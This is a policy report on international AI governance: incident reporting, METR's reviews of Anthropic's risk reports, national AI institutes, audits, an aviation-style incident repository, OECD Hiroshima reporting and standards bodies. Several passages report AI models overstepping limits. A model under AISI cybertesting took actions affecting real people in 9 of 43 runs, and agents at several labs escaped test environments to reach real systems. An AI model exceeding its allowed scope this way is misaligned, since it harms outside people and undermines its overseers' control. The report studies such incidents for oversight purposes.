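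No newspaper could have done that search. Any entry in the OECD's monitor would also reflect when Anthropic chose to publish, because the software looks only at recent news. Anthropic published at least seven months after the January incident.

Anthropic's August risk report disclosed other things that outsiders couldn't have known. One was a model, called Model 2, that the company uses internally and has no plans to release. Another was an eleven-month gap in the filters meant to stop its models from helping to build biological weapons. The gap affected 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A company that keeps such things quiet will look safer than Anthropic in any count of incidents based on news. This gives every company a reason to disclose less and makes such comparisons between companies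 misleading.

Scientists also need records of near misses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to examine how to calculate the risk of AI-assisted attacks or loss of control. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened, and the near misses that could stand in for them are poorly documented. Without better records, the UN Panel and everyone else will find it hard to quantify these risks.

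### What reviewers learned from the unpublished version

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models that pursue goals their developers did not intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes checked that judgement for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material that the public version left out.

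Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to its safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing some of the withheld examples, they also concluded that Anthropic's monitoring of its own models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful scientist who saw only the public version would have judged the monitoring too favourably. The UN Panel would normally have the same problem, because it must work from existing research.

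The terms of the review were not ideal. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text. It did neither, and METR changed no conclusions while the company was checking the text. But METR knew only what Anthropic had written in its internal report, so it could not have discovered a problem that the company had overlooked or left out.

In November METR published two more assessments, based on much wider access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found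 most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

So METR learned more but could disclose less of what it learned. The companion study gives readers the main conclusions and a table of which important evidence METR could and could not discuss, and they have to trust METR for the rest. That may be acceptable to an American official who knows its staff, but a Chinese or Brazilian official has less reason to accept the word of an American non-profit that examines American companies with their consent.

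Each of these METR reviews opens with a short statement of what the company was entitled to redact, whether it used that right and whether the conclusions depend on the missing material. This practice deserves to be widely copied, and an intergovernmental body could make it standard for every outside assessment without seeing any confidential material itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also included such a statement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in that pilot, which examined the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Four competitors were therefore willing to work with the same outside assessor, though all four are American.

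### What national institutes can see

Government institutes get similar access, mostly by agreement. In August 2024 the American institute that later became CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to receive major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on companies' cooperation, and neither institute has a general legal right to demand a model.

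Evaluators such as AISI can receive much more access than customers do. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 without the safeguards that normally block hacking, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. AISI published an account of this in August 2026. The report embarrassed both the company and the institute, so its publication is a good sign of AISI's independence.

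The episode also shows a risk of having the UN run its own laboratory. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, as it did for all such tests at the time, and has since stopped doing so. If skilled testers backed by a national government can cause this kind of accident, a new international laboratory could too, and its member states would then have to agree on who compensates the victims.

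The European Union has gone further than Britain or the United States. Its AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and to fine a company that refuses. But the Commission can't easily obtain a model if the company's own government has told the company to withhold it. The American order of June 2026, for example, cut off the EU's own cybersecurity agency.

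The institutes' international network mostly shares methods. At its launch, members reported on a joint test of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. Several institutes ran the same kinds of test, partly in different languages, and compared their results. Later exercises extended this to AI agents. The work is useful because small differences in settings can change a score, and institutes can learn to avoid the resulting errors without handling confidential material. But an institute that holds a company's private material does so on terms agreed with that company, so membership in the network does not entitle Kenya's institute to see what the UK's has seen.

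The network could still pass on more than it does. An institute that finds a serious weakness could tell the other members which model has it, how serious it is and whether the developer has fixed it, without explaining how to exploit it. Companies would probably accept this if their access agreements provided for it from the start. Sharing this information would give the smaller members a reason to belong besides training.

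### Audits that stay inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December they set dates. By 31 December, each company is to set up its own team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, and the companies aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by then.

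These audits could make the models safer for users everywhere, but they are unlikely to inform anyone abroad. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. None of the five dated commitments it lists includes publishing an audit or giving it to another government. Although an investor in Singapore can read Nvidia's audited accounts, a hospital there has no comparable right to read the company's safety audit.

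Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe warned that an organisation shouldn't provide services to a developer and later audit it. Few people can evaluate the most capable models, and many of them have worked with these six companies. A foreign government would want to know at least who the auditor is, what else the company pays it for and which models it examined.

A short public statement after each audit would fix much of this. It could list the models audited and the access the auditor had, give the main conclusion and include a redaction statement like METR's. The OECD could publish these statements alongside the voluntary company reports it already collects through the Hiroshima framework. Unless the conclusions were bad, companies would lose little by agreeing.

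### A neutral repository and the example of aviation

A more ambitious proposal, usually modeled on aviation, is a neutral repository of risk information. Companies and testers would report failures and near misses in confidence, and the host would remove identifying details and circulate the lessons.

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an ambiguous instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at TWA.

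An American reporting scheme for pilots is perhaps the best evidence that a neutral host can obtain information that a regulator can't. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, set up the scheme in 1975 but soon recognised that pilots would hesitate to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and publishes the lessons. The FAA waives penalties for unintentional violations if the pilot reports within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents. The scheme has received more than two million reports.

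Something similar to the Virginia near miss happened in AI in 2026, when models being tested at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI reached real systems outside the tests. Each organisation investigated separately. If one had promptly warned the others, they might have checked their own connections. Anthropic's four incidents all involved tests by the same outside firm, and any other customers of that firm would have wanted to know about them.

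But a repository would have had nothing to circulate about the January incident until August, because Anthropic didn't know about it. A pilot notices nearly hitting a mountain, whereas an AI company may have to search millions of transcripts to discover an incident, and a confidential repository does nothing to make it search. The proposal therefore also needs an agreed standard for how often companies search their records and what they look for.

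The FAA's role is also hard to reproduce. NASA's promise of confidentiality works because the FAA, as the regulator, promises leniency. Neither the UN nor the OECD can waive a fine in Brussels or stop a lawsuit in California. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop suggested legal safe harbours to encourage disclosure, but only national legislatures can create them. They would have to be narrow. A company that promptly reports a near miss could reasonably be spared a fine for it, but it should still have to compensate people whom its system has actually hurt. Otherwise, companies could use reporting to avoid liability for their worst cases.

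Secrecy is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation. A pilot's account of a confusing chart is no use to a terrorist, but a detailed account of how an AI agent broke out of a test could help an attacker repeat it. It might also reveal how the company trains its models, which Anthropic's redactions were meant to protect. The workshop's participants favoured tiers of disclosure, with general lessons for a wide audience and details only for trusted technical bodies. That is sensible within one country, but countries disagree about who should count as trusted. An international body that stored attack methods and had staff from many governments would also be an attractive target for intelligence services. Companies would assume that it leaks and send it only trivial cases.

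Aviation suggests a way around this, because its confidential reports don't go to an international body either, but stay with national schemes. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, receives the results of accident investigations. Under its rules, the country where a crash happens investigates it, and the countries that designed and built the aircraft may take part. The purpose is to prevent future accidents rather than to assign blame. Rival governments have cooperated on these terms for decades.

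An AI repository could copy this division of labour. The raw reports would go to national institutes or to bodies like MITRE, an American non-profit that already runs a confidential scheme for reporting attacks on AI systems. These organisations would send the international host a page or two on what went wrong and what fixed it. The OECD's form would work for this if a code replaced the product's name. The host could then see that five reports concern the same product without knowing which one, and could ask the national institute to look into it.

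Escapes from test environments are the best incidents to start with. Every developer wants to avoid them, the useful lesson is often mundane, such as that someone left an internet connection on, and many developers have already been embarrassed by them. A one-year trial would show whether companies report anything they weren't already going to publish. If they don't, governments will have to choose between requiring reports by law, as California does, and continuing to rely on the news.

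## Building shared good practice and standards

Even a simple lesson, such as checking a test's internet connection, has to reach other companies before it can help them. A convener can speed this up by writing the lesson down, collecting public reports on who follows it and passing it to the organisations that write technical standards. It is harder to show that this changes what companies do.

Red teaming, or adversarial testing, means attacking a model before release to find its weaknesses, and it is a useful example for tracing this process.

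### From a principle to a fine

| Stage | Example | What it means for red teaming | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | OECD AI principles, 2019 | Systems should stay safe under foreseeable misuse | Criticism |
| Code of conduct | G7 Hiroshima code, 2023 | Developers should test before and after release, with red teaming among the methods | Criticism |
| Public reports | Hiroshima reporting framework, 2025 | Organisations describe how they test | Removal from an OECD web page |
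| Detailed guidance | OECD due diligence guidance, 2026 | Companies look for risks, fix them and check that the fix worked | A complaint to a government office |
| Technical standard | ISO and IEC standards | Testers use common methods and keep common records | Loss of customers who require the standard |
| Law | EU AI Act, 2024 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must conduct and document adversarial testing | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

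Red teaming did not pass through these stages in order. Armies and computer security firms used it long before anyone applied it to chatbots, and OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts attack GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. That July, seven American companies promised the White House to red-team their models. The G7 added red teaming to its code of conduct in October, and the European Union made adversarial testing a legal duty in 2024, before any company had filed a Hiroshima report.

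The G7 and the OECD took up red teaming, which leading developers already practiced. Spreading it is still useful, because a software firm in Bucharest may never have heard of it. But OpenAI's description of red teaming in its report under the Hiroshima framework is not evidence that the framework led OpenAI to do it.

### How the OECD's definition of AI became law

The OECD's five principles are that AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be robust, secure and safe, and that the people behind it should be accountable. These principles are very general. For example, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes the 2019 text as saying that those involved in AI "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems". A company could satisfy this principle with a web page or a 200-page technical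 report.

Governments revised the principles in May 2024, after chatbots had become widespread. They added that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that risks causing undue harm. They also added references to misinformation and the environment.

The OECD has influenced law most clearly through its definition of an AI system. The US Congress copied the 2019 version almost word for word into the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, including the phrase "human-defined objectives".

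The European Commission's draft AI Act of April 2021 used a different definition, covering software that used any technique on an attached list, which included machine learning and ordinary statistical methods. Critics objected that the list would catch simple spreadsheets and soon be out of date. In November 2023, while negotiators were still working on the Act, the OECD published a revised definition of an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions that can influence ...". The final Act repeats those 12 words exactly, and its preamble says that the definition should align closely with the work of international organisations. The Council of Europe's AI treaty and California's SB 53 use close variants.

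This is an achievement for a body that cannot bind anyone. A company that sells in the European Union and California can use much the same test to decide whether each law covers its product. But legislators needed a definition anyway, and borrowing one took little effort. The definition determines whether a company has duties, not what they are, so its success doesn't show that governments would copy a demanding safety practice as readily.

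### The Hiroshima code and its 39 questions

G7 leaders issued the Hiroshima code on 30 October 2023. CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process* lists the code's 11 voluntary actions for developers, which range from finding and reducing risks to labelling AI-generated content and researching safety. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (2024) quotes the action on sharing information, which includes "evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous, intended or unintended capabilities". A developer that followed this fully would share its red team's findings as well as the fact that it had a red team.

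In March 2024 the G7's technology ministers asked the OECD for a way to monitor whether companies were following the code. The OECD drafted a questionnaire and tested it between 9 July and 6 September 2024 with 20 organisations from 10 countries. The participants included large technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI, according to the *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). Afterwards the G7 planned to remove overlaps with other reporting schemes, build an online form and create a brand for participants. The pilot included organisations from Britain, the Netherlands, Spain and Switzerland, but by late November 2026 no organisation based in those countries had published a report.

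The framework opened on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. All 13 published a report that year, though Amazon did not publish its report until the end of October.

The first version had 39 questions in seven areas:

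1. identifying and evaluating risk
2. managing risk and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. governing the organisation and handling incidents
5. showing which content is AI-generated
6. researching safety
7. using AI for the public good

The first round of reporting under the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) used open-ended questions with no page limit. One was about how the organisation tests a system, for example by red teaming, before moving it beyond development. Respondents were supposed to explain their methods, but many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the main outside study of the round. Such questions tended to get general answers. On privacy, for instance, companies said they had policies but gave little detail about how they removed personal information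 from training data.

### Who reports and who doesn't

By 19 November 2026, about 44 organisations had published at least one report on the OECD's website. The 56 participants in RTR's count appear to be the organisations that had pledged by May 2026 to use the framework's new version. Only about 21 of them had done so by 19 November. Some may be late, as Amazon was in 2025.

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI have reported in both years, and Google appears to have as well. Meta and xAI have never reported. The list of pledges published by the OECD (2026) includes Mistral, the leading French developer, but Mistral had not filed a report by 19 November. Amazon had also pledged but had not updated its 2025 report.

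No Chinese developer has reported, and none is allowed to. Bogen and colleagues explain that an organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that adheres to the OECD's AI recommendation. China meets none of these conditions. The rule also excluded organisations from 13 countries whose governments had joined the Hiroshima process's group of supporters, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Bogen and colleagues recommend admitting them, which seems an easy improvement, since a scheme for sharing good practice gains nothing by excluding companies that want to describe their testing.

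Political encouragement seems to matter a great deal. Japan launched the Hiroshima process, and nine of the first 24 reports came from Japanese organisations. No French organisation reported in 2025, but after the OECD launched the new version in Paris during France's G7 presidency, ten of the next 35 reports came from France.

The companies that report also tend to have better safety records. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade nine leading developers. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind the three highest grades, from C to C+. They are also the only three of the nine that have filed Hiroshima reports. Filing a report is one of the index's 37 indicators, but a single indicator is too small a part of the grade to explain the gap. Companies with more to show are probably more willing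 to report voluntarily. The framework therefore collects the most information about the developers that outsiders already know best.

### What the first reports revealed

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, September 2025) analysed the first 20 reports. Many organisations said they used red teaming, according to a summary in the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. Developers of highly capable models also described capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs extra safeguards. Some organisations used AI to test other AI systems. A few used "purple teaming", in which attackers and defenders work together, according to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*. Technical labels for AI-generated content, such as watermarks, were much rarer.

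In announcing these results, the OECD (2025) said that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". The evidence shows only that developers reported taking such steps, since the OECD states on its website that it does not review or verify submissions. A convener that wants rival parties to trust it should make this clear in its press releases too, by writing "companies report that".

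Bogen and colleagues read all 24 reports that organisations had filed by late November 2025, surveyed 110 people and interviewed others who knew the framework. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on its models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, which use or sell systems built on AI. About a third relied heavily on links to other documents, which a company can change later without anyone noticing.

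The Hiroshima reports ranged from 9 pages to 60, and Microsoft's was the longest. Anthropic's was 10 pages, four fewer than the report from Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Because Anthropic's report is so short, readers can't use these reports to compare the company with Microsoft. The length doesn't mean that Anthropic is secretive, since it publishes far more elsewhere.

Companies described their red teaming but rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Suppose two developers both write that they red-team every model before release, but one pays 40 outside experts to attack it for six weeks while the other has two employees try a few prompts in an afternoon. Both statements would be true, but they wouldn't help a hospital choosing between the products tell which was tested more thoroughly.

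A few facts would distinguish the two: how many hours the testers spent, whether they worked for the developer, whether they could test the model with its safeguards off, and whether the developer has ever delayed a release because of their findings. The number of weaknesses found would be a worse measure on its own, because a careful red team finds more and would make its employer look bad.

Brookings, which published the study by Bogen and colleagues, takes donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, all of which file Hiroshima reports. One of the study's authors has since joined Amazon's cloud business. The study discloses these ties, and it criticises large developers for being selective about what they reveal, so the donations don't seem to have softened it much.

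### Tick boxes and AI agents

The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. Model developers, application developers and deployers can now focus on the questions relevant to their role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations say they follow a practice and read how they do it. These changes address some of the complaints about the first round, and small firms should find the new form easier to complete.

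The OECD first said that its next review would draw on reports received by 1 September 2026. According to its *Inside AI risk management*, it later moved the deadline to 15 January 2027, so no full review of the second round exists yet. OECD staff have instead begun publishing short articles about the 31 reports submitted between June and September.

One of these articles, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, uses the new format to compare how organisations assess the risks of AI agents, which the OECD could hardly have done from the 2025 essays. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or use agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use and the systems it can reach.

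The low figure is worrying because in 2026 agents under test reached real systems outside the tests. Some of the other 18 organisations may do such assessments but not have mentioned them. One of the eight that did mention them, a firm with fewer than ten employees, checks which tools each AI product can reach and what the product could do without a person acting. Any other small firm could copy that check in an afternoon, which is the sort of peer learning the framework is supposed to produce.

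Version 2.0 adds no checking of the answers. Under the pilot's rules, OECD staff confirm that an organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* also says that the OECD may remove an organisation from its page of recognised participants if it gives false information, acts against its own report or lets more than a year pass without a new one. Someone outside the OECD would have to discover the first two, but the OECD can identify the third from the dates of the reports. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not filed again by 19 November 2026. All nine reports were more than a year old by then, and the OECD's website still displayed them. Marking them as out of date would be a simple way to show that the rules have consequences.

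### The six steps of due diligence

A company that reads in a code that it should manage risk may still not know where to start. In 2026 the OECD published its Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, which sets out six steps. The OECD has used the same steps since 2018 in advice to companies in general. Bradley (2026), in *What Companies Need to Know About the OECD's New Guidance*, summarises them for clients of a consultancy. Applied to red teaming, they might work as follows for a developer that sells a medical chatbot:

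1. **Put responsible conduct into company policy.** The board decides that no model goes on sale without red teaming and names an executive who can stop a release.
2. **Identify and assess risks.** Testers discover that the chatbot recommends dangerous doses when a patient describes symptoms in Portuguese.
3. **Stop, prevent or reduce the harm.** The developer delays the Portuguese version and retrains the model.
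4. **Track the results.** Testers repeat the attack after each update and record how often it works.
5. **Communicate.** The developer tells hospitals what it found, what it fixed and what remains risky.
6. **Provide remedy.** If the chatbot has already injured a patient, the developer helps to put that right, for instance by paying compensation.

The last two steps go beyond what most people mean by red teaming. A company can test thoroughly and fix what it finds without ever telling the hospitals that bought the previous version.

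The guidance also covers more companies than the Hiroshima code, which the G7 wrote mainly for developers. The guidance applies to companies that supply AI developers with data, computing power or money, and to businesses that only use AI. An investor in the chatbot's developer could therefore ask for the test results before putting in more money.

The guidance is voluntary, but the OECD's wider rules on business conduct come with a complaints system. About 50 governments have committed to run an office, called a National Contact Point, that hears complaints against multinational companies. A patients' group could complain there that a developer had ignored a known danger. The office can offer mediation and publish its conclusions, but it can't fine the company or order it to do anything. The Hiroshima framework provides even less, since a reader who spots a false answer has no obvious place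 to report it.

### How ISO, the IEC and the ITU divide the work

A guide can include advice to test a model, while a technical standard describes how to do it in enough detail that two laboratories should get similar results. ISO and the IEC share most of the general work on AI standards. ISO covers most industries, and the IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Computing falls under both, so they have run a joint committee on it since 1987. Its AI subcommittee, SC 42, was created in 2017 and writes standards on vocabulary, risk management and testing. It has also begun work on a document about red teaming.

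The ITU's standards cover the formats that carry video and sound, as well as AI that manages phone networks. Companies can join the ITU alongside states and propose standards. The three organisations coordinate partly through joint events. The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) lists exchanges on AI standards in New Delhi and Geneva and a joint summit planned for Seoul in December 2025. The organisations' areas of work overlap. Deepfakes, for example, concern all three because detecting them involves AI, electronics and the networks that carry them.

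SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers how an organisation manages AI. Independent auditors can certify a company against it, and Anthropic obtained a certificate in January 2025. This is a stronger check than a Hiroshima report because an outsider examines the evidence. But the auditor looks at the company's management process, such as whether it assigns responsibility for risks and reviews them regularly. A company with a well-run process could pass even if its model is easy to trick.

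A standard can also acquire legal force. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a European standard formally recognised by the EU is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. European standards bodies often adopt ISO and IEC texts, so text drafted by an SC 42 working group may affect whether a product can be sold in Germany. For general-purpose models, a code of practice that experts drafted for the European Commission in 2025 fills the gap until standards exist.

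Who attends the drafting meetings therefore matters. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE and Dahua, were shaping the ITU's standards on facial recognition, and that governments in Africa and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. American companies have long been just as active in other standards groups. Taking part means paying experts to travel and read drafts for years, which favors large companies and rich countries. Each national member of ISO has one vote, but voting on the final text gives a member much less influence than helping to write the first draft. Paying for experts from poorer countries to attend would do more for neutrality than any change to the voting rules.

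### Does reporting change what companies do?

The best argument for publication is that it lets companies learn from each other and lets outsiders check their claims. Both happen to some extent. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations used the reports to see how others handle governance and risk. The Future of Life Institute uses them in its grading, and the OECD can now count how many organisations assess an AI agent together with its tools. None of this would be possible if companies sent their answers to the OECD in confidence.

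Participants also say that writing the report helped them. Researchers interviewed 11 of the first 19 organisations to report. Many said that getting departments to agree on terms and responsibilities was as valuable as the published text, according to the OECD's article *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (not the study of the same title by Bogen and colleagues). This is plausible because, in a large company, the lawyer who signs off a safety claim may never have met the engineers who run the tests.

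But these are the views of organisations that chose to take part, and better meetings do not necessarily make models safer. Bogen and colleagues asked a more relevant survey question, whether completing the report had helped change company policy, but they did not publish how many respondents said yes.

Companies' conduct is less encouraging. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels of ability. Three of those four file Hiroshima reports, so reporting did not prevent companies from weakening or dropping their pledges, though it may have slowed them.

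Law seems to have had more effect. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Meta and xAI had never filed a Hiroshima report, so the framework is unlikely to explain their actions. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, also noticed that companies in the first round cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in the reports may therefore be steps that companies were taking anyway to comply with the law.

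Supporters of the framework see this overlap as an advantage. CeSIA, a French research centre, compared version 2.0 with the AI Act and its code of practice. According to the OECD's *Bridging frameworks*, CeSIA found that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, align strongly or partly. A company can reuse much of its legal paperwork and make some of it public. Many of the documents required by EU law otherwise go only to regulators, so this benefits a buyer in Brazil, who has no right to see what a developer sends to Brussels.

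Climate reporting offers a more hopeful precedent. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how companies' voluntary and inconsistent emissions reports led to a common framework in 2017 and later to legal requirements. When Britain made listed companies publish their emissions in their annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European firms. The cut followed a legal duty, but earlier voluntary reports had helped show regulators what to ask for. The Hiroshima framework could help AI regulators in the same way. The comparison is limited because carbon dioxide is measured in the same unit at every company, while red-team exercises differ between companies.

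A legal duty doesn't guarantee good information either. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that 20 summaries were missing and that the researchers had found several of the published ones only by accident.

Saeri and colleagues also show what voluntary disclosure tends to leave out. They searched public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. Of the developers of general-purpose AI in their sample, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, although experts consider developers highly responsible for dealing with it. The 15% figure may understate how openly the leading developers discuss misalignment,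 because the researchers chose companies by stock market value, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers recommend asking each company which risks it faces and which safeguards address each one. The OECD could add this to its form, so that the public could see if a developer left the row for misalignment blank.

Many participants would dislike that. When researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, several objected strongly that rankings would discourage companies from taking part and punish honest ones. This is a fair objection to rankings, especially if a company loses marks for admitting a failure. But the OECD can publish a table of each participant's answers without ranking them, and leave the grading to others such as the Future of Life Institute, which already does it.

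Researchers could now get better evidence on whether reporting works. About 16 organisations have reported in both rounds, which allows a comparison of what each said about testing in 2025 and 2026, although the questions have changed. Bogen and colleagues suggest asking companies how their practices have changed and whether the framework was the reason. The companies would still be reporting on themselves, but a journalist could check an answer as specific as "we hired outside testers in March after reading Microsoft's report".

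The OECD could also check some reports itself. The pilot rules for version 2.0 allow it to ask for supporting information that it will not publish. It could pick three reports a year at random, ask each organisation for the records of its latest red-team exercise, and have an outside expert say publicly whether the records match the report. Even with only three checks a year, no organisation would know in advance whether it would be chosen.

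## Whether rival powers will accept the same forum

The OECD's reporting scheme can reach OpenAI and Microsoft but not DeepSeek, because China doesn't belong to the organisation. The United States and China both belong to the UN, but China supports the UN's new AI bodies and the United States objects to them.

### From no vote to 117 against 2

On 26 August 2025 no government asked for a vote on the resolution that created the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. The United States was willing to vote alone that day. At the same meeting it insisted on a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and lost 114 to 1, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. But it let the AI text pass, perhaps because months of negotiation had already removed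 most of what it disliked. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, warned that nobody should mistake the bloc's "considerable flexibility" in the talks for giving up its main demands.

A month later the American government made its opposition explicit when Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN meeting that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies, as Axios (2025) reported. When the General Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the Panel's 40 members, the United States requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

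America's allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as Russia and China, as the Associated Press reported in *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. Ukraine supports the Panel but abstained because it objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov of Russia's Sberbank. The other 72 UN members didn't vote. That is weak evidence of disapproval, since small delegations often miss votes, but it means the 117 countries in favor made up only 61% of the membership.

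### The American objections

Lauren Lovelace of the US mission told the General Assembly that the Panel and the Dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. She is wrong about the Panel, which summarises research and can't regulate anyone. A stronger version of her objection is that non-binding texts can become binding later, as the OECD's definition of AI did when the European Union put it into law. Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so countries that build no advanced models could outvote the few that do and write the first draft of such norms. Guterres also opened the Global Dialogue in July by calling for a global governance system for AI, which gave American officials who heard him some reason to think the talks were meant to lead to rules.

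In her second argument, Lovelace said "we will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" if authoritarian governments that want surveillance societies might sway them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already criticized Chinese companies for trying to shape standards for facial recognition, and Chinese companies were active in drafting such standards at the ITU. The argument is much weaker against the Panel, which is a group of scientists, than against bodies where governments and companies negotiate a text. Chinese and Russian nationals hold three of the Panel's 40 seats. Two American professors, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, are members, and four other members work mainly for American technology companies. An American boycott would only increase the influence of the governments that stay.

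She also criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN chose the members. The UN had published its criteria and the number of applicants, but governments had to vote on the finished list as a whole, so Ukraine, which objected to one person, had to abstain on all 40. Britain voted in favour but asked the members to publish how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements. The Panel could satisfy Britain and weaken the American complaint by publishing those rules, which would take it very little effort.

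Kratsios (2026) made the economic case in New Delhi the same month, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*. He argued that policies built around speculative risks protect the dominant companies and cut developing countries off from the AI economy. He said AI governance "must be local" and described the Global Dialogue as one of many forums with "a general atmosphere of fear". He proposed that countries instead buy chips, data centres and models from American companies ("They build it; it's yours") and run them under their own laws.

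Some of this is persuasive. Large companies can afford compliance staff that a start-up in Nairobi can't, and a clinic that never gets a useful AI system gains nothing from a report on its dangers. But four months after the speech, the US government cut off all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. Many of the countries in Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI and chip supply chains, now want reassurance that they will keep their access, according to participants in a discussion Brookings hosted in July. Buyers also can't learn how safe a system is just by buying it.

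The United States doesn't object to every kind of cooperation. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said in June that the White House is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". He added that officials were discussing, but hadn't decided, whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, deepfakes and threats to infrastructure (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). A convener that collected evidence on those harms and left the rules to governments would be closer to the coordination Helberg described than to what Lovelace rejected.

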